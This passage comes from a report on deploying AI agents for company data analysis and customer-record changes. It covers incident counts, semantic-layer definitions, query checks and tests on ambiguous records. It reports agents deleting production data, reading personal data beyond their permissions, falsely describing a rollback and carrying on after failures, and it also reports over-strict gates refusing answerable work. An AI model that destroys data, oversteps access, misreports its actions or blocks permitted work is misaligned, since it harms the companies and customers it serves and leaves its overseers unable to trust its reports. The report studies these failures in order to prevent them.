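Percentages from such collections are easy to misread. In the same registry, 8% of the records about agents that needed a person's approval involved real harm, compared with 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this gap as an effect of autonomy, because 23 of the 25 records in the approval group were security researchers' warnings or demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone.

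The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or made public. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an analysis of 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, has the same limitation because the database holds only publicly reported incidents. In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed that AI agents under test had read personal data and confidential records at Indian organisations. The agents got in through exposed credentials and permissive cloud roles, and the organisations had not detected the access, according to Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026). CERT-In learned of it partly because the AI developers disclosed it. Silent errors, such as a wrong revenue figure, are probably even less visible than unauthorised reading.

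*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the data-security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count includes only cases Cyera collected, so it doesn't show what share of companies were affected.

Experiments can measure how often agents fail because the number of attempts is known. Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials in which agents worked on databases, many with a hazard such as an ambiguous clean-up request. With default settings, agents permanently lost protected data in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model. More than half of the losses affected only a backup copy. These rates are useful for comparing set-ups, but they overstate the risk of everyday work because the researchers chose tasks likely to go wrong.

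No one can yet calculate what share of incidents are really permission faults. The agent's tool access is unknown in all 487 of the registry's records. The AI Incident Database's entry for PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, mentions the broad token in its description. However, its machine-assigned labels list the AI as the cause, so a count based on those labels would miss the token.

### Ownership, inherited access and missing records

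Several of these failures had an organisational cause as well as a technical one. An agent needs a named owner who decides what it may access and reviews that access when the work changes. At PocketOS, a token made for web domains was stored in an unrelated file, and nobody had checked what else it could do. After the deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway pointed to the token's account-wide access. The exposed credentials in India also suggest the lack of an owner, since no one had removed them or noticed their use. An owner could have listed every credential the agent could reach and tested what each one allowed.

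Even in a careful set-up, an agent that inherits an employee's access can have too much. The engineer whose access Kiro inherited, for example, had overly broad permissions. Companies often tolerate broad permissions for people because an experienced engineer rarely uses most of them and hesitates before deleting something. An agent can use any of them within seconds. The employee's permissions are therefore only an upper limit on the agent's access, and most tasks need far less.

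Companies also often lack a reliable record of why an agent acted. Crane presented the agent's written explanation as a confession, but the model produced it after the deletion, in reply to a question. The explanation may be accurate, but the Replit agent also made a confident claim after a failure, and its claim, about the rollback, was false. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 207 file-system incidents and exploits, found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that described its reaction. In at least 20% of the database trials that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing its report.

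A trace records an agent's tool calls, their results and its final answer. It is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, though it cannot reveal everything that influenced the model's choice. For PocketOS, a trace could show whether the agent had checked which environment the volume belonged to before deleting the volume. For Kiro, it could show what information the agent had about the live service when it chose to delete the environment. The public statements from Amazon and the Financial Times do not settle that question.

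## Defining business terms so that the agent does not choose the meaning

A manager at the wholesaler asks the agent for "revenue last quarter". Customers ordered £12.4m of goods in that quarter, and refunds reduced this to £11.1m. The accounts show £9.8m, because the finance team counts a sale only after delivery and £1.3m of the goods had not gone out by the end of the quarter. The sales team follows the first figure and the board follows the last. The agent writes its queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and each of these runs without an error:

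```sql
-- £12.4m: everything ordered
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders WHERE quarter = '2026-Q3';

-- £11.1m: orders less refunds
SELECT SUM(total - refunded) FROM orders WHERE quarter = '2026-Q3';

-- £9.8m: sales recognised in the accounts
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM ledger
WHERE account = 'sales' AND quarter = '2026-Q3';
```

If the board paper needs £9.8m and the agent returns £12.4m, the figure is wrong but no error appears. The agent may also interpret the same business term differently the next time someone asks.

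Some queries are wrong whatever the manager meant. This one should give the value of glassware ordered:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o JOIN order_lines l ON l.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE l.category = 'glassware' AND o.quarter = '2026-Q3';
```

The orders table has one row per order, while the order lines table has one row for each product in the order. Joining them repeats the order's total on every matching line. Suppose a £900 order contains £600 of cutlery and two lines of glassware, worth £100 and £200. A query that calculates glassware sales by adding up order totals counts the £900 twice and reports £1,800, although the customer bought £300 of glassware. Adding up the glassware line amounts would give the right answer.

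Checking an agent's answer against the data doesn't reveal that the agent misread a term, because the figure it reported is in the data. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga et al., 2026) tested models with questions about Indian mutual funds. When a lookup returned a single, vaguely named figure that was not the one requested, three older models gave wrong answers 96 times out of 126. When it returned every candidate figure with a clear label, they were wrong 7 times. In one case, GPT-4.1 was asked for the net inflow into equity funds and received a field called "growth", which held the change in the funds' assets. It reported that number as the inflow, which was 2.9 times the true amount.

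Users seldom learn that the agent made a choice. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of agents on data-science tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 silently worked towards a plausible but wrong target in 39–63% of ambiguous runs. At most 4% of final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that let the user correct it.

Asking the user what a term means only partly solves the problem. *FinInteract* (2026) gives the example of Meta's operating income, which was $46.75bn for the whole company and $62.87bn for the division that runs its apps. Accuracy on such questions was 28.9% at best when models had to ask for the intended meaning, but reached 93–95% when the researchers supplied it. Models often asked the right question but then failed to use the reply to answer correctly. A company can avoid many of these errors by defining its terms in advance.

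### Writing the definitions

A semantic layer is a maintained description of what a company's metrics, filters and table links mean, kept apart from the raw tables. It can start as a page of text. The wholesaler could write one as follows:

1. List the terms that people read in different ways, using past requests and reports. Run the plausible queries for the same quarter and compare the results. Yadav and colleagues count a choice as material only if it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance, which keeps the list short. The wholesaler's revenue figures differ by up to £2.6m, so revenue belongs on it.
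2. Name an owner for each term. The owner must be able to settle a dispute between departments, so revenue should belong to the financial controller and not to the analyst who writes the queries.
3. Give each meaning its own name, and decide what the agent should do when someone says only "revenue".
4. Record the formula, the required filters, the level of counting and the dates on which the definition is valid. The level of counting, which data engineers call the grain, is what one row stands for, such as an order or an order line.
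5. List the terms that have no approved meaning, and tell the agent to ask or decline when it meets one.

The entry for recognised revenue might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Recognised revenue |
| Other words for it | "Revenue" or "sales" in board and management reports |
| Owner | Financial controller |
| Formula | Sum of the amounts in the ledger's sales account |
| Required filters | Posted entries only; no tax; no sales between group companies |
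| Level of counting | One row per ledger entry; never join to order lines |
| Period | Posting date; "last quarter" means the last complete calendar quarter |
| Valid from | 1 January 2026; before that, delivery charges count as revenue |

The validity date prevents a false comparison. If the agent applies the 2026 formula to one year and the 2025 formula to the other, revenue appears to fall even if sales were flat. The owner must decide whether to restate the older figures.

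Default periods also need a written rule. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that asks for clarification when a request is unclear, but applies a default if the user does not reply. If a question about business growth gives no dates, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. It lists its assumptions beside the answer. At the wholesaler, the controller should choose the default period, since a seven-day figure that includes a bank holiday could mislead the board.

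Definitions must also link systems that describe the same thing differently. Sometimes this only requires matching two column names, such as "cust_id" and "client_no" (*Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, 2026). It can also require a rule that nobody has written down. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes an agent that calculated a hospital readmission rate for members of Medicare Advantage, one of two forms of public health insurance for older Americans. Two databases used different names for the two forms, and no written rule stated that a member belongs to only one. The agent merged both forms under the label "Medicare", so the rate covered the wrong patients. The SQL was valid and the first user accepted the result. A clinical reviewer noticed the error days later, and fixing the cause took weeks.

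### A document for the model or rules in code

A company can give its definitions to the model as text or enforce them in ordinary code. The choice affects what happens when the model misreads a definition or finds none.

| Set-up | Who writes the SQL | When a term has no definition | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | The model | The model may invent a formula | The model overlooks or misapplies the text |
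| Document plus code that checks each query | The model, with corrections | The model should decline but may invent a formula | A wrong reading passes the checks |
| Code that builds queries from named metrics | The code | The request fails with an error | The model picks the wrong metric |

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) provides the best evidence for the plain document. It tested three models on 100 questions about a sample retail company with 25 tables of data, and scored 99 of them because one reference query was too heavy to run. Each model answered every question twice, once given only the table structure and once also given a document of about 9,000 characters. The document listed which table to use for "sales", the formulas for measures such as gross margin, and oddities in the data.

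With the document, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 50.5% to 67.7% correct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 46.5% to 68.7% and GPT-5.4 from 45.5% to 68.7%, gains of 17 to 23 percentage points. The three models did not differ significantly with or without the document, so the choice of model mattered much less than adding the document. Depending on the model, the document corrected 22 to 30 wrong answers and made 4 to 8 correct answers wrong.

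Many of the gains came from facts that a table's structure doesn't reveal. For instance, the stock table held a new count for each day. Models given the document used the latest count, while those without it often added the daily counts and reported about 1,000 times the true stock. Most of the remaining errors were in unusually complex queries or in calculations that the document did not define, such as percentiles.

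Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer. They published their questions, code and results, but they tested only one dataset, and the analyst who wrote the document already knew it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the tested models, also graded the answers. Any favouritism should have affected both conditions equally, so it is unlikely to explain the gains.

The test also gave each model a single attempt with no tools, which is not how an agent works. In a briefly reported experiment, an agent that could look up equivalent knowledge with tools did no better than a model given only the table structure. This is a reason to put the main definitions directly in the agent's prompt, where it doesn't have to search for them.

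The model has less room to choose what a term means when code builds the query. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes the usual design, in which each entry in the semantic layer pairs a description for the model with an exact column expression for the code. The model picks "recognised revenue" and "by region", and the code uses their expressions to write the SQL.

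Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, compared this design with letting the model write SQL, using 11 insurance questions and 20 runs of each. On the original tables, the semantic layer got every run right for the questions it covered and none for the others. After the researchers added three tables to cover all 11 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2% through the semantic layer and 90.0% with its own SQL. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 100% and 84.1%. The researchers work for dbt Labs, which sells the semantic layer they tested.

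Their system can still return a wrong number, although they say it fails only with an error message. If the model picks "orders placed" for a board report, the code will correctly calculate £12.4m, which is still the wrong figure.

### Checking each query before it runs

GROUND, a system from Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, lets the model write SQL but runs code over every query first. The code makes seven checks:

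1. Every table and column in the query exists.
2. The query uses the approved formula for the metric.
3. Each join between tables is on the approved list.
4. A count of orders counts each order once, even if the order has several lines.
5. All required filters are present, such as "closed orders only".
6. The query contains the user's access limit, and nothing in it widens that limit.
7. A question about a period has a date filter, and the query doesn't read a whole large table without need.

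If a check fails, the code returns a list of the faults, and the model either tries again, up to three times, or declines. The wholesaler's glassware query would fail the fourth check if the definitions covered order values as well as counts.

Pillai used Claude Opus 4.8 to test four set-ups on 100 questions about invented car dealerships. Each user could see only certain dealers. In one question, a manager for the West region asked for last month's service revenue. Given only the table structure, the model returned a total for every region and included unfinished work.

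| Set-up | What the model received | Broke the access rule | Correct figures | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Table structure | 78% | 0% | 2,140 |
| Retrieval | Descriptions of tables that matched keywords | 53% | 0% | 1,574 |
| Definitions only | Approved metrics and categories | 35% | 50% | 6,102 |
| GROUND | All definitions, the access rule and the checks | 0% | 95% | 10,714 |

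Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes. GROUND used five times as many tokens as the direct set-up, mostly because its prompt contained every definition, and took about 1.3 times as long. Pillai expects that storing the unchanging part of the prompt between questions would save much of the cost, but did not test this.

Only GROUND received the rule for which dealers each user could see. The other set-ups received the user's identity and had to work out the limit, so their access failures don't show that a model ignores a rule it has read. GROUND's queries passed every check at the first attempt on 73 of the 82 questions that needed a query, which suggests that the fuller prompt prevented most failures and the checks caught the rest. GROUND's count of zero access failures is also partly a result of the scoring method, because Pillai scored the queries with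 the same checks that GROUND used to reject them.

A second test answers part of this objection. It used 40 questions about real US vehicle complaints, with reference answers that Pillai wrote by hand. GROUND got all 40 right, while the other set-ups produced correct figures for 62–68% of the questions that needed a query and broke access rules on 25–33%.

The checks were weakest on metrics that nobody had defined. Pillai wrote 40 harder questions, 16 of which asked for plausible measures that were neither approved nor on the list of undefined terms. When asked for "year-over-year change", Claude Opus 4.8 invented a growth formula in all three runs. A list of undefined terms will always miss some, so letting the agent use only approved metrics is safer for important figures.

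Enforcement also doesn't make up for a weak model. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model with downloadable weights, never broke a filter or access rule under GROUND, but it got only 25% right among the harder questions that had a correct figure.

### Deciding by rule when to answer

GROUND still relies on the model to notice an ambiguous request. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes QueryProof, which does this check in code. QueryProof refuses prohibited requests before it calls the model. It abstains if the data doesn't cover the requested period or has nothing that matches the concept, and it asks a question if a phrase matches more than one defined metric. At the wholesaler, "recognised revenue" would match one metric and get an answer, while "revenue" would match several and prompt a question unless the controller had set a default. If a request passes these checks, the model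 writes SQL, which the code checks before and after running it.

During development, Lee tried letting the model choose between matching metrics. This avoided a few needless clarifying questions but produced four times as many wrong answers to ambiguous requests, so Lee switched it off.

Lee measures the false success rate, the share of returned answers that are wrong, including those given when the agent should have asked for clarification or declined. Half of the 80 test questions had no correct answer in SQL because they were ambiguous, unanswerable or prohibited. A larger model (32 billion parameters) returned 65 answers, of which 49 (75.4%) were wrong. QueryProof, using a smaller model (7 billion parameters), returned 37, of which 13 (35.1%) were wrong.

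In 16 of the larger model's 49 failures, the SQL did not run, which a user would notice. Without those cases, its silent-error rate is 33 out of 49, or 0.673. All 13 of QueryProof's wrong answers were to questions it should not have answered. It answered correctly whenever it responded to a question that had an answer.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The larger model received none of QueryProof's definitions or checks, so the result can't show whether a small model with rules beats a large one with the same rules.
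- Lee found five phrases in QueryProof's list of synonyms that could only have come from the test questions. They matched all 16 ambiguous ones. Lee removed them before the test, but knowledge of those questions could already have shaped the design.
- QueryProof handled 53.7% of the questions correctly and the larger model 30.0%. The planned analysis put the gap between 11.2 and 37.5 percentage points. The questions came from only ten templates, however, and a calculation that allowed for this gave a range from −12.5 to +56.2 points, which includes no gain at all.
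- No ambiguous test question involved two defined metrics, so the test never tried the rule that would catch "revenue".

On the 32 ordinary questions, both systems answered half correctly. QueryProof did better because it declined to answer or asked for clarification when it should, and because it handled renamed or retired columns. This supports using rules to decide when to decline or ask, but how much they help is uncertain.

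### Whether better models make definitions unnecessary

Models have become much better at writing SQL. Ganz and Perigaud found that accuracy on the original insurance tables rose from 32.7% with GPT-4 in 2023 to 64.5% with two models from 2026. *The 7-Table Fallacy* describes a stronger result from Jacob Matson of the database company MotherDuck, whose models scored 94–95% on a public benchmark using only the table structure. Matson concluded that well-named tables already give a model everything it needs.

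Good tables help even when the model writes its own SQL. The three that Ganz and Perigaud added raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 64.5% to 90.0% in that setting. But clear names help less when two measures are closely related, as orders and recognised revenue are. Yadav and colleagues renamed the vague fields for three small models. When the figure belonged to something else, such as a different company, mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. When the figure was closely related to the right measure, they fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72.

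Newer models detect more of these problems. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong on 38 of the 126 answers it based on vague fields (30%), while the other seven models that Yadav and colleagues tested were wrong on 69–90%. But detecting that "revenue" is ambiguous doesn't establish which meaning the board has approved, and the manager who asked may not know.

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about a simulated financial company. When the question or a company document stated every rule, the four strongest models got 22 to 25 out of 27 right, provided they could run code. On eight questions that depended on a fact not written in any document, the best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models were right in at most 6. In one example, the sales system listed timing as the reason a customer had dropped a purchase, but on a recorded call the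 customer blamed an outage. These questions also needed more searching, so missing rules do not explain the whole gap. The evidence for these answers did exist somewhere in the company's systems, but an agent can't find a decision that the controller has never made.

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, writes down what business terms mean for its own data analytics agent. *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agent never scored above 21% on internal tests without written instructions, and consistently scored above 95% with them. Definitions account for only part of this gain, because the instructions also cover which sources to use and how to analyse data. Anthropic removes instructions that newer models no longer need, and warns that companies often build support for weaknesses that later models don't have.

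Advice on how to write a join will therefore probably become unnecessary, but a company will still have to choose between £12.4m and £9.8m. It should put most of its effort into recording such choices and keep the technical advice short.

### Upkeep, refusals and wrong definitions

Definitions go out of date quickly. Accuracy on Anthropic's tests fell from about 95% to 65% in a month because the instructions no longer matched the data. Anthropic now keeps the instructions in the same code repository as the tables they describe, and an automatic check flags changes to a reporting table that don't also update the instructions. About 90% of changes to its data models now include such an update.

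The agent also has to read the current version of each definition. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, write that Anthropic's data models can change several times a day, so its agent rereads the instructions in every conversation. They also track the share of queries that use approved definitions. When that share drops in one area of the business, either the instructions there are out of date or people have started asking something new.

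A model can draft definitions, but a person should approve them. Anthropic had a model generate metric definitions from raw tables and past queries, and its agent did worse with them than with a smaller set that people had written. The drafts looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities that the team wanted to remove. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports better results for its author's company's product, which derived its own descriptions and answered dbt's 11 questions correctly in all 220 runs. Both results can hold because software can often infer from the data how tables connect or what a code means, but it can't tell from old queries for all three kinds of revenue which one the company has approved.

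Strict definitions also make an agent turn away answerable questions. QueryProof declined or questioned 16 of the 40 test questions it could have answered. In Pillai's test, the retrieval set-up rejected several answerable questions because its search had not found the right table. Each refusal delays staff, who may respond by exporting the data and doing their own calculations without any checks.

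The wholesaler could reduce this by taking figures for the board, the auditors or the bank only from approved metrics. For exploratory questions, the agent could write its own SQL and label the result as having no approved definition. Anthropic adds a similar note to every answer, giving the type of source, how fresh the data is and who owns it. The company still has no reliable way to catch a plausible wrong answer that nobody questions.

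A wrong definition can do more damage than a missing one because the agent applies it every time. If the controller's formula leaves out one ledger account, every revenue report will be too low, but the reports will be consistent with one another. Checks that rely on the same definitions won't find the error. A wrong rule can also block correct work. QueryProof's code once rejected valid queries because it assumed that two tables with no direct link could never appear together. Lee found this by running known-correct queries through the checks.

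Each definition therefore needs a test against a figure from outside the semantic layer. Anthropic compares its main metrics with trusted dashboards every day. The wholesaler's controller could ask the agent for recognised revenue in four past quarters and compare the answers with the audited accounts, then repeat the test whenever the formula or the ledger changes.

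## Confirming the right record before a change

An agent that uses the right definition of "revenue" can still change the wrong customer's account. Two of the wholesaler's customers, account 4417 at 14 Dock Street and account 8032 at 3 Ferry Lane, are called Harbour Café and share a postcode. The Ferry Lane café asks to cancel tomorrow's delivery. The agent searches by name and postcode, and the search tool returns only account 4417. If the agent cancels that account's delivery, the Ferry Lane café gets supplies it didn't want and the Dock Street café gets nothing.

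### When an agent may act

Zhao and colleagues turn their test for a checked claim into a rule for actions. A request u relies on a set of claims, Π(u), which here includes "only one customer fits this name and postcode". The agent may take an action a only if, for every claim φ in Π(u),

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Qₐ ∩ Vₐ, or φ ∈ Dₐ.

As before, σ ⊆ φ means the tool results show the claim to be true. Qₐ contains the claims the agent put to the user as open questions. Vₐ contains those the user settled or authorised anyway, and Dₐ contains those the agent disclosed in time for the user to undo the action.

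The agent should check a claim with a read-only lookup when one can settle it, and ask when none can. This rule is stricter than weighing the inconvenience of asking against the chance of an error, because it applies no matter how unlikely a second match is.

Better reasoning can't make up for a lookup that hides the second café. Let w be a situation with one Harbour Café and w′ a situation with two, and suppose that every lookup the agent may use returns the same results in both. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its model, prompt and any added checks, and let α(π) be the probability that it acts before asking its first question. Zhao and colleagues prove that

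α_w(π) = α_w′(π) for every policy π.

The proof follows the agent step by step. The request is the same in both situations, so the agent has the same information when it chooses its first lookup. That lookup returns the same result in both, so the agent also has the same information when it chooses its next step, and so on until it acts or asks. An agent that cancels 95% of the time when there is one Harbour Café will therefore cancel 95% of the time when there are two. If the probability of any set of possible transcripts differs by at most ε between the two situations, the cancellation rates also differ by at most ε.

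The same reasoning applies to an added check that uses only what the agent has already seen, such as a line in the prompt or a second model that reviews the action. The check lowers the rate of acting by the same amount in both situations (r_w = r_w′), so it stops correct cancellations as often as wrong ones. To tell the situations apart, the agent needs either new information from a lookup or an answer from the user. With the wholesaler's present search tool, the rule would make the agent ask about every customer, because a single result never shows that only one customer matches.

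### Hidden, counted and listed matches

Zhao and colleagues tested this with 16 requests that each named a record, such as a request to cancel a flight reservation. The model had tools to search, to read a single record and to take an action it could not undo. The prompt gave only the model's role. The researchers varied what the search returned and ran each version 80 times per model. They tested 36 older models and, separately, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the newest Claude and GPT models they could get in October 2026.

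| Matching records | What the search returned | 36 older models acted | Three newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first match, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two | The first match and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
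| Two | Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When nothing in the search result pointed to a second record, both old and new models acted about as often as when only one record existed. The newest models are much more careful, but only when the result gives them a reason to be. For these models, a warning in the tool's description worked less well than a note in the result itself.

After seeing a count, the agent must still open the second record or ask about it. Most older models could report the count correctly when asked, yet opened the second record in fewer than half of their runs. They acted in 8% of the runs in which they had opened it and in 74% of the others. The models chose whether to look, so part of this gap may reflect how cautious each model was. More reasoning can make a model look more often. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which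 it opened the second record from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%.

*Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) reports the same behaviour in real use. In session logs from software that connects coding agents to outside services, no agent requested the second part of a result that was too long to return at once. The finding did not hold in two other sets of logs, and the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' test opened the counted record every time. A company can't assume its own agent will behave either way without testing it.

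Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling the models to ask if a description fitted more than one record. This cut the older models' rate of acting on a counted match from 54% to 9%. However, 16 of the 36 models then acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record matched, and only seven used the instruction selectively. When the search hid the second match, the instruction could not help the models tell the two cases apart, as the proof implies. Each model's rate of acting with one record stayed within 9 percentage points of its rate with two.

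### When the user says there is only one

A clerk's assurance that "there's only one Harbour Café" can make an agent more likely to act even when there are two matching records. Zhao and colleagues added a sentence like this to requests where the search counted two matches. Among 18 older models that acted reliably on a single record, the share of runs in which they acted rose from 65% to 78%. GLM-4.7's share rose from 9% to 95% because it mostly stopped opening the second record.

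A false claim about the record itself had the opposite effect, making older models less likely to act. In another set of tasks, for example, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the folder's record showed one item. When the claim was false, 27 older models that acted reliably on a true claim acted in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. Older models seem to check what a user says about the record they are about to change, but take the user's word about any other record. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks also differed in wording and subject. The newest models never acted on a false claim of either kind.

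### Four lookups for customers who share a name

Zhao and colleagues then tested for this problem in tau-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. The shop's lookup takes a name and a US zip code and returns the first customer who matches. No two customers in the original data share both, so the original tasks could not expose this flaw. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks, then ran thirteen older models on them. Another model played the customer and would give a street address if asked.

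The four lookups would treat Harbour Café as follows:

- **First match** returns account 4417 and nothing else.
- **Every match** returns both account numbers, and the agent can read both profiles.
- **Masked list** returns both account numbers with part of each house number hidden, as in "1* Dock Street".
- **Street check** returns an error saying that two customers match and that it needs a street address. It releases an account number only if the address the agent then supplies matches one of them.

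| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Leaked the other customer's details | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match, other customer stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| First match, average of both storage orders | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Masked list | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
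| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |
| No second customer | – | – | – | 66.0% |

With the first-match lookup, no model changed the wrong account when the database stored the right customer first. When it stored the other customer first, the models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did little better, with 18 wrong-account changes in 80 conversations, but they made none when the lookup returned every match.

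Returning every match exposed the other customer's data, because the agent had to read both profiles to tell them apart. In nearly a third of conversations, it then repeated a detail found only in the other customer's records, such as an email address or order number.

Masking hid most of those details from the agents, but they still had to find out which customer they were serving, and they did so by offering the choices they could see. A question like "Are you the Harbour Café in Dock Street or the one in Ferry Lane?" reveals the other café's street to the caller and gives a dishonest caller two answers to pick from. The agents named the other customer's street in almost two thirds of the conversations where this was possible.

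With the street check, the agent has no choices to read out, so it asks an open question: "What is your street address?" Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 64 of 80 tasks, about as many as the 67 of 80 they completed when there was no second customer.

The zeros in the table follow from the design if the customer is truthful and knows the address. Zhao and colleagues did not test a customer who lies. Anyone who knows that Harbour Café is in Ferry Lane could pass the check, so a company still has to authenticate the caller. The street check also changes two things at once. It names the detail that separates the accounts, and it withholds both accounts until the agent supplies that detail. Listing every match and telling the agent to ask for the street might bring much of the same benefit, but nobody has tested that.

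For the wholesaler, the right lookup depends on who is using it. A clerk who is already allowed to see both accounts can safely get a full list with addresses, but an agent that talks to customers directly needs the street check.

### Questions that can't settle the matter

Asking the user to confirm a record helps only if the answer identifies a single record. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about the account. In ten cases the user's reply fitted both customers, and in the other four the user told the agent to carry on. Asking "Is this the Harbour Café account?" would fail in the same way, because the answer would be yes for both cafés.

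A strict identification rule can prevent the agent from completing tasks if it has no question that the customer can answer. Zhao and colleagues added a note to each result saying that other customers might match, and told the agent not to accept a name and zip code in that case. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then completed only 2 of 80 tasks in which no second customer matched, down from 67, because the agent could identify the customer only by an email address that the customer didn't have. Before tightening its rules, the wholesaler should make sure that every customer record includes a detail the customer will know and the agent can check.

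### How common the problem is

Few business tools return only the first of several matches, as tau-bench's does. Zhao and colleagues had a model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly do so. A more common fault is to limit the number of results without indicating that more might exist. Among tools from public servers and toolkits that limit their results, 85 (40%) had this fault. Nearly all of those allow at least ten records, so the wholesaler's two cafés would both appear, but a search for "Smith" could still leave out the right customer.

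The fix is often simple, because in 73 of the 85 tools the underlying service reported that there were more results and the code connecting it to the agent dropped that information. A company can look for the fault by adding duplicate customers to a test database and reading exactly what the agent receives. The researchers chose the servers and toolkits by hand, so the percentages may not hold for company software in general.

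### Matching the record to the request

After the agent has chosen a record, the harness can still check the choice before the change goes through. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, describe a gate that works as follows:

1. List the records that the action needs, such as a customer and an order.
2. Find every plausible candidate for each one.
3. Give each candidate a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request.
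4. Let the action through only if the best score is above a threshold τ and leads the runner-up by more than a margin δ. Otherwise, ask the user.

Suppose the minimum score τ is 0.8 and the minimum lead δ is 0.2. If Dock Street scores 0.90 and Ferry Lane 0.88, the best score is high enough but the lead is only 0.02, so the agent asks which record is meant. The lead matters because two near-identical records can both fit the request well.

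Babu and Indukuri tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing one of several people called Alex. The models always chose the right tool but, without a gate, used it on the wrong record in 24–26% of runs. Both versions of the gate prevented all of these errors, but task completion fell from about 74% to 31.7% with one version and to 26.0% with the other, which also required evidence for each choice.

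For every 100 tasks, the less strict gate prevented 26 wrong actions and about 42 correct ones. The loss would be smaller in practice, because the test counted a task as unfinished when the agent asked a question, and a user's answer might have let it finish. Even so, the gate was too cautious. Without it, the models made no errors when several customer accounts or document versions looked plausible, and made almost all their errors when the choice depended on dates or when nothing in the data could settle it. The wholesaler could therefore apply a gate mainly to the kinds of request its own agent gets wrong.

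The researchers wrote their gate as instructions to the model, so nothing enforced it. Ordinary code can enforce a narrower check. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes code that compares a proposed change with the customer and order records the agent has already retrieved, and blocks mistakes such as cancelling the wrong order. Neither method can find a customer that the search left out. If the search returns only Dock Street, the gate has no runner-up to consider, and the code doesn't block the change because the order does belong to the account the agent retrieved.

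### Tracing where each value came from

Another kind of check looks at the inputs to a tool call. An agent may invent an account number, or take the amount for one customer's refund from another customer's invoice. She and colleagues built a system, ProvenanceGuard, that stops an action unless it can trace it to the user's request, the tools' documentation or earlier tool results. It checks only actions that change something, in three stages:

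1. Does the chosen tool suit the current step of the task?
2. Can each input that should come from the data be traced to it? A refund of £540 passes if the records show three broken cases at £150 each plus 20% tax. The wording of an email is exempt, because the agent is supposed to write it.
3. Does the available information support only one action? The model that answers this doesn't see the proposed action, so that it can't simply find reasons to approve it.

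A language model makes most of these judgements, so they can be wrong. She and her colleagues compared the system with a single-step check, which asks a model once whether the action matched the request. Averaged over 11 models, the system let through 2.1% of bad runs on tasks that mostly lacked necessary information, compared with 44.3% for the single-step check. On a broader set of office tasks, the system let through 18.7%, compared with 32.4%.

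ProvenanceGuard interrupted a modest share of the runs that were going well. On the office tasks it interrupted 13.0% of them, compared with 31.2% for the single question. On the other tasks it interrupted slightly more good runs than the single question did (14.5% against 10.9%), but there were only 34 to test. Each case cost about $0.011 on average. With a fast model the checks took 2.9 seconds, a delay that would hardly matter for a refund.

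*PolicyGuide* (2026) has a stricter rule for inputs. Its instructions require the model to note the source of every value before making a change, and if a record holds the value, the model can't rely on the user's word alone. For example, a clerk's claim that a case costs £160 would not override an invoice that lists it at £150. The model must also never use a value from one record in a change to another.

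Tracing works well against invented and mixed-up values, but it would not have prevented the error with the Ferry Lane café. The agent copied account number 4417 from the search result, so the number has a valid source. The wholesaler has to fix the lookup before tracing can prevent this error.

### Testing the change against company policy

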